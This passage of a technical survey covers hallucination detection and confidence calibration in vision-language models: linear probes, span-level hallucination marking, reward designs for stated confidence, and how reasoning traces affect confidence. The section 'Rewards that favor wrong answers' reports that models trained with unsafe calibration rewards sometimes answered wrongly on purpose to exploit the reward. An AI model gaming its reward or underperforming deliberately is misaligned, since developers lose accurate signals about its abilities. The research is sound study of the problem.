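Wang and Lai's method, CLOSE, adds a linear probe to catch some of the hallucinations that the model affirms. The probe trains without human labels, using four signals from the hidden states:

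- **Image dependence:** how much the hidden state at the object's name changes when a gray image replaces the real one. A small change suggests a hallucination.
- **Novelty:** how far that hidden state is from its ten nearest neighbors among objects in earlier images.
- **Visual drift:** how much visual information the hidden states have lost since the caption began.
- **Hesitation:** how widely a late layer spreads its probability over possible words just before the name.

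No single signal works on every model. Visual drift had an AUROC of 0.72 on LLaVA but 0.51 on Qwen, while novelty had 0.53 on LLaVA and 0.71 on Qwen. CLOSE therefore ranks the objects by each signal and adds the ranks. It labels the riskiest 12.5% as hallucinated and the safest 50% as real, ignores the rest, and trains the probe on these provisional labels. The probe's AUROC was 90% to 94% of that of a probe trained on human labels. However, Wang and Lai used some labeled images to choose which layers to read.

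CLOSE then combines the two judgements by rank:

risk = 0.7 × rank by self-questioning + 0.3 × rank by the probe

Each rank is the share of earlier objects that looked less risky. Suppose a cup ranks at 0.70 by self-questioning and 0.95 by the probe. Its combined risk is 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.95, or 0.775. If CLOSE is set to refuse 20% of objects, it refuses the cup when this risk is higher than 80% of the combined risks it has stored. If that cut-off is 0.76, CLOSE refuses the cup. Self-questioning alone would have kept it, since its rank of 0.70 is below 0.80. Because only the order matters, the same rule works for LLaVA and Qwen despite their different scales.

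CLOSE runs this check while the model is writing. When it rejects an object, it deletes the text back to the object's name, bans that name and lets the model continue. If the model keeps returning to rejected objects, CLOSE goes back to the start of the phrase, and may end or delete the sentence. A table of synonyms and misspellings catches attempts to write the object another way. In one kitchen scene, LLaVA wrote "bowel" after CLOSE banned "bowl".

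The table shows what CLOSE removed from captions of 500 photographs, leaving aside hallucinations that the CHAIR script had miscounted.

| Model | Share of objects to refuse | Hallucinated objects remaining | Real objects lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 422 | 0 of 1,232 |
| | 20% | 177 | 50 |
| | 30% | 86 | 144 |
| | 40% | 29 | 276 |
| | 50% | 13 | 412 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | none | 313 | 0 of 1,212 |
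| | 20% | 67 | 47 |
| | 28% | 38 | 104 |
| | 35% | 14 | 189 |

As the model refuses more often, it loses more real objects for each hallucinated one it removes. On LLaVA, moving from the 40% setting to 50% removed 16 more hallucinated objects but lost 136 more real ones. Most of the benefit comes from self-questioning. At the 20% setting on LLaVA, self-questioning alone left 204 hallucinated objects and lost 76 real ones, and adding the probe improved both figures modestly. Captioning these photographs took 7% to 20% longer with CLOSE.

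The setting controls how many objects CLOSE refuses, whereas conformal thresholds are meant to limit how many errors remain. A model that hallucinates little therefore loses more real objects at the same setting. Qwen2.5-VL-7B began with only 163 hallucinated objects, and refusing 35% removed 246 of its 1,083 real ones. CLOSE also checks only whether objects are present, so it would not detect a misread invoice total, though an agent could try the same kind of question on a single field of the invoice.

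### Marking the hallucinated words

A warning about a whole answer doesn't show a reviewer which part may be wrong. Teams in the 2026 SHROOM-Visions competition had to mark which characters were hallucinated in English, French, Italian and Chinese answers about images. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that came first in three of the four languages.

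People found the task difficult too. Three annotators marked each answer, and 80% to 86% of the characters counted as hallucinated were marked by only one of them. They disagreed, for instance, about whether to mark a correct description attached to a wrong object, and whether a correct guess at where a photograph was taken counts as unsupported. The competition therefore scored how well a system's probabilities correlated with the share of annotators who marked each character, as well as how much the system's marked passages overlapped with the annotators'.

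Ehsan and colleagues compared probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-VL with a committee of five vision-language models, most of them fine-tuned for the task, that marked hallucinated passages directly. On the team's own test data, the best probes reached correlations of 0.41 to 0.50, depending on the language, compared with 0.43 to 0.52 for the best single models and 0.46 to 0.54 for the committee when it kept the characters that at least two members had marked. More elaborate probes did little better than simpler ones. Adding probes to the committee did not improve results overall because their mistakes were too similar to those of its members.

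Characters marked by more committee members were also marked by more human annotators. On average, 0.1 of the three annotators marked a character that no model had marked, while 2.1 marked a character that all five models had marked. The committee did best on errors in reading text, with a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.40 for invented content. A second model's reading of the total is therefore a practical alternative to a probe for the invoice agent, though it requires running another large model.

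## Training models to state well-calibrated confidence

All the signals so far leave the vision-language model as it is. A developer can instead train the model until its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Recent attempts mostly use reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question several times, software gives every answer a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. A common version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compares each answer with the others to the same question:

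advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one less likely.

Models trained to reason are usually given a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the confidence they state. This reward encourages guessing, as do benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know".

### Why the true probability earns the most

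Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the Brier score from the usual reward. If c is the stated confidence and "correct" is 1 or 0,

reward = correct − (c − correct)²

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of reading an invoice total correctly. If it states 90%, it receives 0.99 when it is right and −0.81 when it is wrong, which averages 0.27. If it states 60%, it receives 0.84 or −0.36, an average of 0.36. Stating 50% gives 0.35. For any chance p of being right, the average works out as

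average reward = p² − (c − p)²

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence c equals p, the probability that the answer is right, so the model earns the most reward by stating p. The first term grows with p, so the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Training doesn't require knowing p, because confidence closer to p earns more on average over many questions.

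Damani and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter text model. They took questions that come with ten paragraphs of evidence and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked information it needed. After training with the usual reward, the model was right 63% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model this accurate would get the same two scores if it always claimed to be certain. With the new reward, accuracy was 62%, calibration error 0.03 and AUROC 0.69. The benefit carried over only partly to six unfamiliar datasets, where calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after the usual training.

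*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that in this kind of training, a model can learn only from confidence values it already produces. If every sampled answer to a question states 95% confidence, the model gets no signal that 60% would have received a higher reward. Some methods therefore begin with supervised training on examples with varied confidence.

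### Rewards that favor wrong answers

Small changes to the reward can let a model score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. If the Brier penalty counts k times as much as correctness, a calibrated answer with probability p of being right scores p − k·p(1 − p) on average. With k = 2 and p = 0.3, that is −0.12, so a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores higher, at zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that this reward is safe only if k is at most 1. They also found that models trained on text questions with unsafe rewards sometimes exploited those rewards on selected questions.

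Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one, another standard way to score forecasts, causes the same problem. The reward becomes 1 + ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. A calibrated answer with a 60% chance of being right then gets an average reward of −0.07, which is again less than the reward of almost 0 for an answer that is sure to be wrong and has a stated confidence near zero.

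Tan and colleagues designed some safe rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others that do the reverse. The trained models tended to lean in the intended direction. For an agent that pays invoices, penalizing overconfidence more seems preferable because an unnecessary review costs much less than a wrong payment.

### A confidence phrase after every sentence

A single confidence level for a whole answer can hide an early mistake. In an example from *MMBoundary* (He, Polisetty and colleagues, 2025), a model mistakes a drum for a shield, reasons coherently from that mistake and states high confidence in its wrong answer. MMBoundary trains models to add a phrase such as "but I can't confirm this" or "with total certainty" to each sentence, so that they mark a doubtful observation before reasoning from it.

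To choose the phrases for the first training stage, the method scores each sentence using four signals. Two are its average negative log-likelihood and average token entropy, and the others are:

- **TokenSAR:** a version of negative log-likelihood that gives more weight to words that matter to the meaning.
- **CLIPScore:** how well the sentence matches the image, according to CLIP, a separate model that compares images with text.

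The software rescales the signals and averages them with equal weights. The printed formula adds CLIPScore without reversing it, so a closer match between sentence and image raises the uncertainty score when it should lower it. The average determines which of five confidence levels a sentence gets, and each level has 40 stock phrases. The cut-offs between levels depend on the mean and spread of the scores in the training data, so a typical sentence gets the second-highest level regardless of how often such sentences are correct.

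The model first learns to write these phrases from 55,000 labeled sentences. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for three things:

1. The sentence agrees with a reference explanation written by GPT-4o.
2. The stated confidence matches whether the sentence is correct.
3. The stated confidence matches the score from the four signals.

The second and third rewards can conflict. Both use a squared error with equal weight, so their expected sum is highest when the stated confidence is halfway between the true probability and the internal score. If a sentence has a 50% chance of being right but an internal score of 90%, the model maximizes that sum by stating 70%.

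He et al. trained LLaVA-NeXT 7B on A-OKVQA and ScienceQA, and also tested it on CulturalVQA, which was not part of the training. The table shows the calibration error for whole answers. SaySelf, an earlier method, trains a model to state one confidence per answer.

| Version | A-OKVQA | ScienceQA | CulturalVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, asked for a confidence phrase | 0.511 | 0.574 | 0.572 |
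| SaySelf | 0.345 | 0.386 | 0.375 |
| MMBoundary, first stage only | 0.392 | 0.419 | 0.408 |
| MMBoundary without CLIPScore | 0.337 | 0.372 | 0.358 |
| MMBoundary without the third reward | 0.343 | 0.372 | 0.368 |
| MMBoundary | 0.316 | 0.354 | 0.337 |

Reinforcement learning lowered the error by about 0.07, while the image signal contributed about 0.02. The third reward helped despite the conflict, but accuracy on A-OKVQA was higher without it (86% versus 84%). The remaining error, above 0.3, is still large. Since 84% of the answers on A-OKVQA were right, overconfidence can explain at most about half of the error, and the rest must come from low confidence in correct answers. SaySelf also separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better on that dataset, with an AUROC of 0.69 versus 0.66.

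The step-by-step results are harder to interpret. To measure step error, He and colleagues compare the confidence in each sentence with 1 if the sentence is correct or 0 if it is wrong, without grouping sentences of similar confidence. By that measure, a model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% has an error of 0.42, while an equally accurate model that always claims certainty has an error of 0.30. MMBoundary's lower step error (0.30 on A-OKVQA, against 0.38 for SaySelf) may therefore partly reflect more accurate sentences.

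A better test of whether early warnings stop errors from spreading is to compare MMBoundary with a variant that rates its sentences only after writing the whole answer. The variant's accuracy was 3 to 5 percentage points lower on the three datasets. This suggests that stating doubt while answering helps, though final accuracy cannot show whether the model caught a particular mistake.

### Separate confidence for seeing and reasoning

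Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, train a model to describe the image, reason about it, answer, and then state two confidences, one for the description and one for the reasoning. The method combines them by their harmonic mean:

combined confidence = 2 × visual × reasoning / (visual + reasoning)

Suppose an agent has to add up the items on a blurred invoice. It states a visual confidence of 0.3 because it can barely read the prices, and a reasoning confidence of 0.9 because the addition is simple. The combined confidence is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 0.45. The ordinary average would be 0.60, which gives too much weight to the easy addition. The separate scores also indicate that the agent needs a sharper photograph rather than a second attempt at the sum.

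The harmonic mean is a practical choice that doesn't follow from the rules of probability. If the two numbers were independent chances of success, the chance that both steps succeed would be their product, 0.27. Training instead adjusts both numbers until their combined value matches accuracy. In a comparison of four formulas, the harmonic mean gave the lowest calibration error, 0.098, against 0.107 for the geometric mean, 0.121 for the lower of the two numbers and 0.145 for the ordinary average.

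The training questions come with correct answers but not with correct descriptions, so Xiao and colleagues needed a substitute label for visual confidence. They run the model's description through the model twice, once with the full image and once with 80% of the image patches hidden. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, measures how much the token probabilities change, and H is the average token entropy with the full image. The visual-certainty score is

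S = ln D − ln H

A description's score, S, is high if the description depends on the image (high D) and the model had little doubt about its wording (low H). For example, if D is 0.8 and H is 0.2, S is 1.39. If hiding the image changes little, so that D is only 0.1, S is −0.69 with the same H. The software compares each score with the others in the same training batch and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Training rewards the model for stating a visual confidence close to that number. An average description therefore gets a target of about 0.5, regardless of how many images the model reads correctly.

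The score resembles VAUQ and, like VAUQ, gives high visual certainty to a confident misreading of the image. Xiao and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to judge whether 1,500 descriptions were correct, and the score separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.75. When they examined wrong answers with relatively high combined confidence after training, the most common cause was still a misread or invented visual detail.

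They trained Qwen3-VL models on 12,000 questions and tested them on thirteen benchmarks, mostly of mathematics and other reasoning. The table shows the averages.

| Model | Version | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | original | 52% | 0.52 | 0.421 |
| | strongest earlier method | 70% | 0.69 | 0.167 |
| | VL-Calibration | 73% | 0.76 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | original | 61% | 0.55 | 0.401 |
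| | strongest earlier method | 73% | 0.67 | 0.171 |
| | VL-Calibration | 76% | 0.76 | 0.071 |

For the 4B model, the strongest earlier method was the reward of Damani and colleagues, applied to images. Asking for two confidences instead of one lowered the calibration error only from 0.167 to 0.164. Adding the visual-certainty score lowered it to 0.121. Adjusting the penalty on each word of the description by up to 10% lowered it further, to 0.098. With this adjustment, words with low visual certainty were penalized more when the answer was wrong.

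The improvement was uneven. On MMMU-Pro, the 4B model's calibration error was 0.335, almost the same as the best earlier method's 0.340. On the counting benchmark CLEVR, the original model's error was already 0.025, and training raised it slightly to 0.035.

VL-Calibration gives the calibration penalty twice the weight of correctness, which is unsafe according to Tan and colleagues' result. Accuracy rose considerably, so the model evidently did not learn to fail on purpose in general. But average accuracy could have risen even if the model did so on some of the hardest questions, where the incentive is strongest.

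Xiao and colleagues also tested the models on DynaMath, a set of mathematics problems, with the images removed. The original 4B model's average confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.70, while VL-Calibration's fell from 0.83 to 0.22. VL-Calibration's low confidence is a much clearer warning for an agent whose image upload has failed.

### Training on clean and noisy pairs

Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, trained a model to be less confident when an image is damaged. They first added increasing noise to the parts of images that held the important evidence, and found that accuracy fell sharply but confidence barely changed. They measured confidence by averaging token probabilities over the whole response, not by using a number the model states.

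They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,936 questions, each with a clean image and a noisy copy. One part of the reward is larger the more the model's confidence on the clean image exceeds its confidence on the noisy one. The other part adds the confidence on the clean image if the answer is right and subtracts it if wrong.

Unlike the Brier penalty, the second part does not encourage the model to state its true probability of being right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model states confidence c, from 0 to 1, the average reward is 0.6c − 0.4c, or 0.2c, which is highest at full confidence. If the chance is below 50%, zero confidence is best. The reward therefore encourages a gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, but not confidence that can be read as a probability.

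The results on Math-Vision, a set of competition problems with diagrams, fit this analysis. After training, adding noise to the images lowered confidence about four times as much as before, and hiding part of the image or changing the viewpoint also lowered it. On clean images, AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.59, but calibration error fell only from 0.65 to 0.62. An agent could use the drop in confidence to detect a damaged photograph, but it could not apply a 2% error threshold to these scores.

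Du and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 8.8% on four benchmarks, but for a larger system in which Gemini 2.5 Pro criticizes the answers and votes on them. On Math-Vision, training alone raised accuracy from 23% to 26%, the larger system without the training reached 38%, and the two together reached 42%.

### Rewarding "I am not sure"

*SAVOR* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for abstaining. During training, the model answers each question eight times. "I am not sure" earns a bonus if most of the answers are wrong and incurs a penalty if the question proves answerable. Because the software compares the answers with the correct one, this can discourage a mistake that the model repeats every time, which checking only whether the answers agree would miss.

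SAVOR also uses a Brier penalty and rewards suitable confidence in individual details. Its main tests measure hallucination more directly than mathematics problems do. On the hardest part of POPE, which asks whether particular objects are in an image, its calibration error was 0.085, compared with 0.272 after training with GRPO but without the confidence rewards.

### Good calibration from base rates

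These trials show that training can bring confidence much closer to accuracy on the tested tasks, but not that the model checks its own work before stating a number. Suppose the model in the earlier example learns to state 95% for every printed invoice and 50% for every crumpled receipt, matching its accuracy on each. Its calibration error is zero, yet it cannot tell which receipts it has misread. The Brier reward is higher for this behavior than for always stating 100%, and it would be higher still if the model could learn to make finer distinctions.

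In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility for VL-Calibration, whose confidence they found to depend little on its written reasoning. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) notes a related problem in text models, which often state different confidences when they give the same answer several times. It proposes rewarding models when their right answers agree and their wrong answers differ, to make agreement a better signal. If this also works with images, an invoice agent would be less likely to give the same wrong total every time.

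## Experiments on how written reasoning changes confidence

Many current vision-language models write a reasoning trace before they answer. Reasoning often makes the answer more accurate, but experiments published in 2026 mostly found that it does not make the model's confidence more trustworthy. It makes token probabilities a worse guide to errors, and stated confidence depends little on what the trace contains.

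### The same questions with and without reasoning

Welch and colleagues asked four open-weight models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the same questions in two ways. In one, they requested only an answer, and in the other, they told the model to think step by step first. They also compared Qwen3-VL-8B with its Thinking version, which its developers trained to reason without a special prompt.

The experiments used four datasets. MathVista and the image-only part of MMMU-Pro require reasoning over several steps, and OK-VQA asks questions about photographs that also require general knowledge. Oxford-IIIT Pet served as a control because it asks only for the breed of a cat or dog, a task where reasoning should help little.

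Token entropy covered only the final answer's tokens, not the reasoning trace. The agreement score used ten sampled answers. The table gives each score's rejection ratio for Qwen3-VL-8B. A ratio of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means one no better than chance.

| Dataset | Measure | No reasoning | Prompted reasoning | Thinking version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | Accuracy | 64% | 70% | 80% |
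| | Token entropy | 0.413 | 0.171 | −0.056 |
| | Self-check | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 |
| | Answer agreement | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |
| MMMU-Pro | Accuracy | 38% | 46% | 57% |
| | Token entropy | 0.479 | 0.376 | 0.403 |
| | Self-check | 0.380 | 0.409 | 0.112 |
| | Answer agreement | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| OK-VQA | Accuracy | 56% | 52% | 56% |
| | Token entropy | 0.510 | 0.174 | 0.065 |
| | Self-check | 0.465 | 0.441 | 0.190 |
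| | Answer agreement | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| Pet breeds | Accuracy | 79% | 76% | 77% |
| | Token entropy | 0.735 | 0.205 | 0.086 |
| | Self-check | 0.709 | 0.314 | 0.538 |
| | Answer agreement | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |

On MathVista, prompted reasoning raised accuracy, but the ratio for token entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.171 while the ratio for agreement rose from 0.345 to 0.684. In the Thinking version, token entropy was slightly worse than rejecting answers at random. The other three models showed the same general pattern under prompted reasoning.

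The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, does not show this loss. For token entropy on MathVista, it improved from 0.146 to 0.130 because the model made fewer mistakes.

On pet breeds, however, prompted reasoning halved agreement's ratio for one model and lowered it for the other three. Token entropy without any reasoning gave the best warning on that dataset. Welch and colleagues did not test invoices, but reading a printed total is probably closer to recognizing a breed than to solving a mathematics problem, so an invoice agent might get a better warning if it reads the total before it starts to reason.

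Agreement was not always the best score for a reasoning model. With Qwen3-VL-32B on MathVista, the self-check reached 0.711 and agreement reached 0.501. But the self-check reached only 0.083 with the small Gemma 3 model on the same questions, so a developer would have to test the self-check on the model in use.

Measuring agreement between sampled answers also takes a lot of computation when a model reasons. The Thinking version wrote an average of 1,373 tokens of reasoning for each MathVista question, usually to produce an answer of one or two tokens, so ten samples would take about 14,000 tokens per question.

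### Why a settled trace makes its answer look certain

Welch and colleagues attribute the loss to what they call implicit answer conditioning. A model's token probabilities depend on everything it has written so far, so the probability of an answer written after a reasoning trace measures how well the answer follows from that trace. Once the trace contains "so the total must be $7,240.00", the model gives a probability near 1 to a 7 after the dollar sign in the final answer, whatever the invoice shows.

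The rules of probability show where the doubt has gone:

p(answer | image) = Σ p(trace | image) × p(answer | image, trace)

The sum runs over all the traces the model might write. In the earlier invoice example, the model gave 0.55 to "7" and 0.43 to "1" without reasoning. Suppose that 55% of its traces conclude 7 and 43% conclude 1, and that the model then repeats the trace's conclusion with a probability of 0.99. A single answer would show a confidence of 0.99, but ten traces would split roughly six to four, so agreement would be about 0.6. The model's overall uncertainty is about the same as before, but it now lies in which trace the model writes, and repeated sampling can still detect it.

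Several experiments support this explanation. Welch and colleagues cut off MathVista reasoning traces at successive points and measured the probability of the model's final answer. This probability rose at nearly the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong. Confidence was lower for longer traces, so length alone cannot explain the rise. On OK-VQA, final answers that the trace mentioned more often had higher probabilities, even among wrong answers. Agreement and the self-check hardly varied with the number of mentions.

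In another test, Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned about 200 MathVista questions and answered them several times in one conversation, with all its earlier text still visible. After a single round, the probability of the answer rose almost to 1. An agent that reconsiders its answer in the same conversation will therefore learn little from the probability of its second answer.

In the most direct test, Welch and colleagues edited the reasoning trace while keeping the predicted answer fixed. For 3,900 OK-VQA questions whose traces contained that answer, they replaced every mention of it with a placeholder and recomputed the answer's probability. The rejection ratio of sequence probability, the product of the answer's token probabilities, rose from 0.141 to 0.475, compared with 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210, so most of the recovery came from hiding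 the answer.

Masking worked less well on MathVista, where it raised the ratio from 0.115 to 0.200, compared with 0.522 without reasoning. It recovered only 21% of the loss there, compared with 94% on OK-VQA. A worked solution can imply its result without stating it. For example, a hidden 48 is easy to infer from "12 × 4 =". Masking itself also does damage in mathematics, since random masking lowered the ratio to −0.032.

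### Doubt that remains in the trace

If the uncertainty has moved into the trace, the trace's token probabilities might still help predict errors. In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) tested this on 1,000 yes-or-no questions from POPE about whether an object was in a photograph. The AUROCs below measure how well each score separated wrong "yes" answers, where the object was absent, from right ones.

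| Model | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no reasoning | 0.899 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 0.492 | 0.647 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B Thinking | 0.716 | 0.759 |

The Qwen results agree with those of Welch and colleagues. GLM's answer entropy remained useful despite its reasoning, so the size of the effect seems to depend on how developers train a model. But Singal did not test a version of GLM without reasoning, so reasoning may have lowered GLM's score too.

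Trace entropy requires no extra model runs when the software records token probabilities, but it is a modest signal. Each reasoning model wrongly said "yes" to only about 35 objects, so the AUROCs are uncertain. For 11 of the Qwen model's 34 errors, trace entropy was below the median for correct "yes" answers. A cut-off low enough to catch any of these quick, confident mistakes would also reject more than half of the correct "yes" answers.

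Trace length did not make up for the lost signal either. The Thinking model gave no clear answer to 22% of the questions. Singal set those aside and also rejected the fifth of the remaining answers with the longest traces. The model was right on 93.8% of the answers left, which covered about 63% of all questions. At the same coverage, the version without reasoning was right on 96.7% when its answer entropy was used to choose which answers to keep. In this test of simple questions about what an image contains, reasoning made both the answers and the warning signal worse.

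### Replacing and hiding parts of the trace

Many closed models don't provide token probabilities, so users have to rely on the confidence a model states. Yang and colleagues tested whether this stated confidence depends on the model's reasoning at all. They focused on Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and on the VL-Calibration versions, which Xiao and colleagues trained to state separate confidences in what they see and how they reason. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers recorded the probability of each rating.

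They divided each trace into a description of the image, the reasoning and the answer. They then swapped one part for an alternative and compared the ratings before and after the swap, P and Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q)/2

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section. The result is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Yang and colleagues counted results up to 0.1 as nearly unchanged. For example, if a model first gives 80% to a rating of 9 and 20% to a rating of 8, and then gives 50% to each, the result is 0.07.

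The table shows how often confidence stayed nearly unchanged in the 4B models. The ranges cover four mathematics benchmarks.

| Part replaced | Original model | VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The result for descriptions is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers told the model that wrote the alternative descriptions to keep them consistent with the image and the answer, and confidence should not change when one accurate description replaces another. The result for answers is more worrying, because two different answers to a mathematics problem can't normally both be right.

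In a second experiment, the researchers blocked the model's attention to some or all of the trace's tokens while it stated its confidence, but left the answer visible. Confidence fell modestly as they hid 25%, 50% and 75% of the trace, then rose when they hid all of it. If confidence came from assessing the reasoning, it should have been lowest with no reasoning to assess. Perhaps fragments of a trace look like poor reasoning to the model, whereas without any trace it judges the answer from the question and the image alone.

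A model could ignore its reasoning trace and still have very reliable confidence if it checked its answer directly against the image. In Wang and Lai's tests of image captions, models judged individual objects slightly better when they could not see the caption they had written. The hiding experiment shows that the trace has little influence on confidence, but it does not show what the confidence is based on instead.

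### Two scores for trajectory grounding

Yang and colleagues used these experiments to define two trajectory-grounding scores. A "trajectory" is the reasoning trace of a single answer. Both scores use the model's average confidence, which is calculated by dividing each rating by 10, multiplying it by the rating's probability, and adding up the results.

self-grounding = average of (confidence with the trace visible − confidence with the trace hidden)

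pair-grounding = average of (confidence with a sound component − confidence with a flawed one)

Both scores can range from −1 to 1. If a model's average confidence on a question is 0.85 with its trace and 0.80 without it, that question contributes 0.05 to self-grounding. A score of zero means the trace makes no difference on average, and a negative score means hiding it raises confidence.

Pair-grounding requires traces with known errors. Given the correct answer, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote a sound description and solution for each question. A smaller model then changed either one detail of the description, such as a count or a color, or one step of the reasoning. Simple rules were used to change the answer. This process produced 18,295 examples for each component, drawn from ten benchmarks.

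The table shows averages over the ten benchmarks. The AUROCs and calibration errors come from the tests by Xiao and colleagues, who averaged over thirteen benchmarks, so the figures differ slightly from those given earlier.

| Model | Version | AUROC | Calibration error | Self-grounding | Pair-grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | original | 0.537 | 0.432 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| | VL-Calibration | 0.764 | 0.116 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
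| Qwen3-VL-8B | original | 0.561 | 0.402 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| | VL-Calibration | 0.768 | 0.081 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

VL-Calibration cut the 8B model's calibration error from 0.402 to 0.081, while the model's self-grounding score fell from 0.079 to −0.018. The trained models' negative scores are very small. The 95% confidence interval includes zero for the 4B model (−0.037 to 0.013) but not for the 8B model (−0.029 to −0.005). It is safer to conclude that the trained models' confidence hardly depends on the reasoning trace than that it consistently responds to the trace in the wrong direction.

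VL-Calibration must have learned more than its average accuracy on each benchmark. If it always gave that average as its confidence, its AUROC would be 0.5 within every benchmark, but it averages above 0.76. It may distinguish between questions in the same benchmark by recognizing hard questions or unclear images, neither of which requires checking the trace.

The pair-grounding scores are low partly because the planted errors are hard to spot. The altered descriptions differ from the sound ones in a median of 1.6% of their words. Another vision-language model, asked to pick out the flawed version, was right for 72% to 76% of the pairs, compared with 50% by guessing. If it guessed whenever it saw no difference, it noticed only about half of the errors. Even so, the average drop in confidence was small, at 0.084 or less. All the models responded least to errors in the description of the image,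 the part that matters most for an agent reading an invoice.

### What happens to confidence after "wait"

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" partway through a reasoning trace. Yang and colleagues found at least one such phrase in 22.5% of the original 4B model's traces and 57.2% of VL-Calibration's. They cut each of these traces just before the phrase and again at the end of the sentence containing it, kept the final answer the same, and measured the model's confidence at both points.

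Confidence changed by at most 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49.0% for VL-Calibration, and it did not drop consistently for either. In one example, the original model expressed hesitation six times in its reasoning, reached a wrong answer and rated its confidence 9 out of 10.

A hesitation may not justify lower confidence. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label the behavior in 15,282 traces from 15 small open models, seven of them vision-language models (*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*). Training a model to reason made expressions of doubt three to seven times more common. Vision-language models were right 16 percentage points less often when they expressed doubt, but that comparison mixes easy and hard questions. When Nyandwi and colleagues compared several traces for the same question, the difference shrank to 2 points for the reasoning models,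 within the margin of error.

Traces in which those models corrected themselves were right 15 percentage points more often than other traces for the same question. A "wait" can introduce either a real doubt or a successful correction, so steady confidence after it may be reasonable. An agent that asked for human review whenever its trace contained "wait" would therefore probably request many unnecessary reviews.

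Sometimes, however, a model expresses a justified doubt in its reasoning and then answers anyway. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) asked models about short simulated videos in which, for example, a wall hid the outcome of a collision, so the right response was to decline to answer. A large Qwen3-VL model declined 38% of the unanswerable questions without reasoning and 29% with it. Among the reasoning version's unsupported answers, 24% followed a trace that expressed doubt. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, declined more often with reasoning (49%) than without it (34%). Pramono and colleagues conclude that whether reasoning makes a model more or less cautious depends on how its developers trained it to reason.

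### Too dependent on the trace, or not dependent enough

Welch and colleagues and Yang and colleagues measured different kinds of confidence, so the trace can have too much influence in one study and too little in the other without the findings conflicting. Welch and colleagues' main finding concerns the probability of the answer's tokens, which rises as the trace settles on that answer. Yang and colleagues studied the confidence the model states as a number, which barely changes when someone alters or hides the trace. In Welch and colleagues' tests, repeated mentions of the answer hardly changed the self-check either. Both signals can fail to reveal an early misreading of an image, because the misreading makes the wrong answer's tokens more probable without lowering the stated confidence.

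Both studies used only open-weight models. Welch and colleagues tested four models of up to 32 billion parameters, only one of which was trained to reason, and the models' answers were mostly a word, a number or a chosen option. Yang and colleagues' main models have at most 8 billion parameters. They found similarly weak grounding in one model from another series, InternVL3.5-8B, but it is built on a Qwen language model. Most of their benchmarks are mathematical, but the problem also appeared in a small test on GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, where VL-Calibration lowered the 8B model's pair-grounding from 0.145 to 0.011.

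Evidence from larger models comes mainly from text. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models for an answer and their confidence, and later let them choose between giving that answer to a user and saying "I don't know". The tests included four reasoning models, among them Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, on four sets of questions. In 15 of the 16 pairings of model and question set, stated confidence predicted the model's later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.16. Stated confidence in these models seems to reflect how committed they are to an answer as well as how likely it is to be right.

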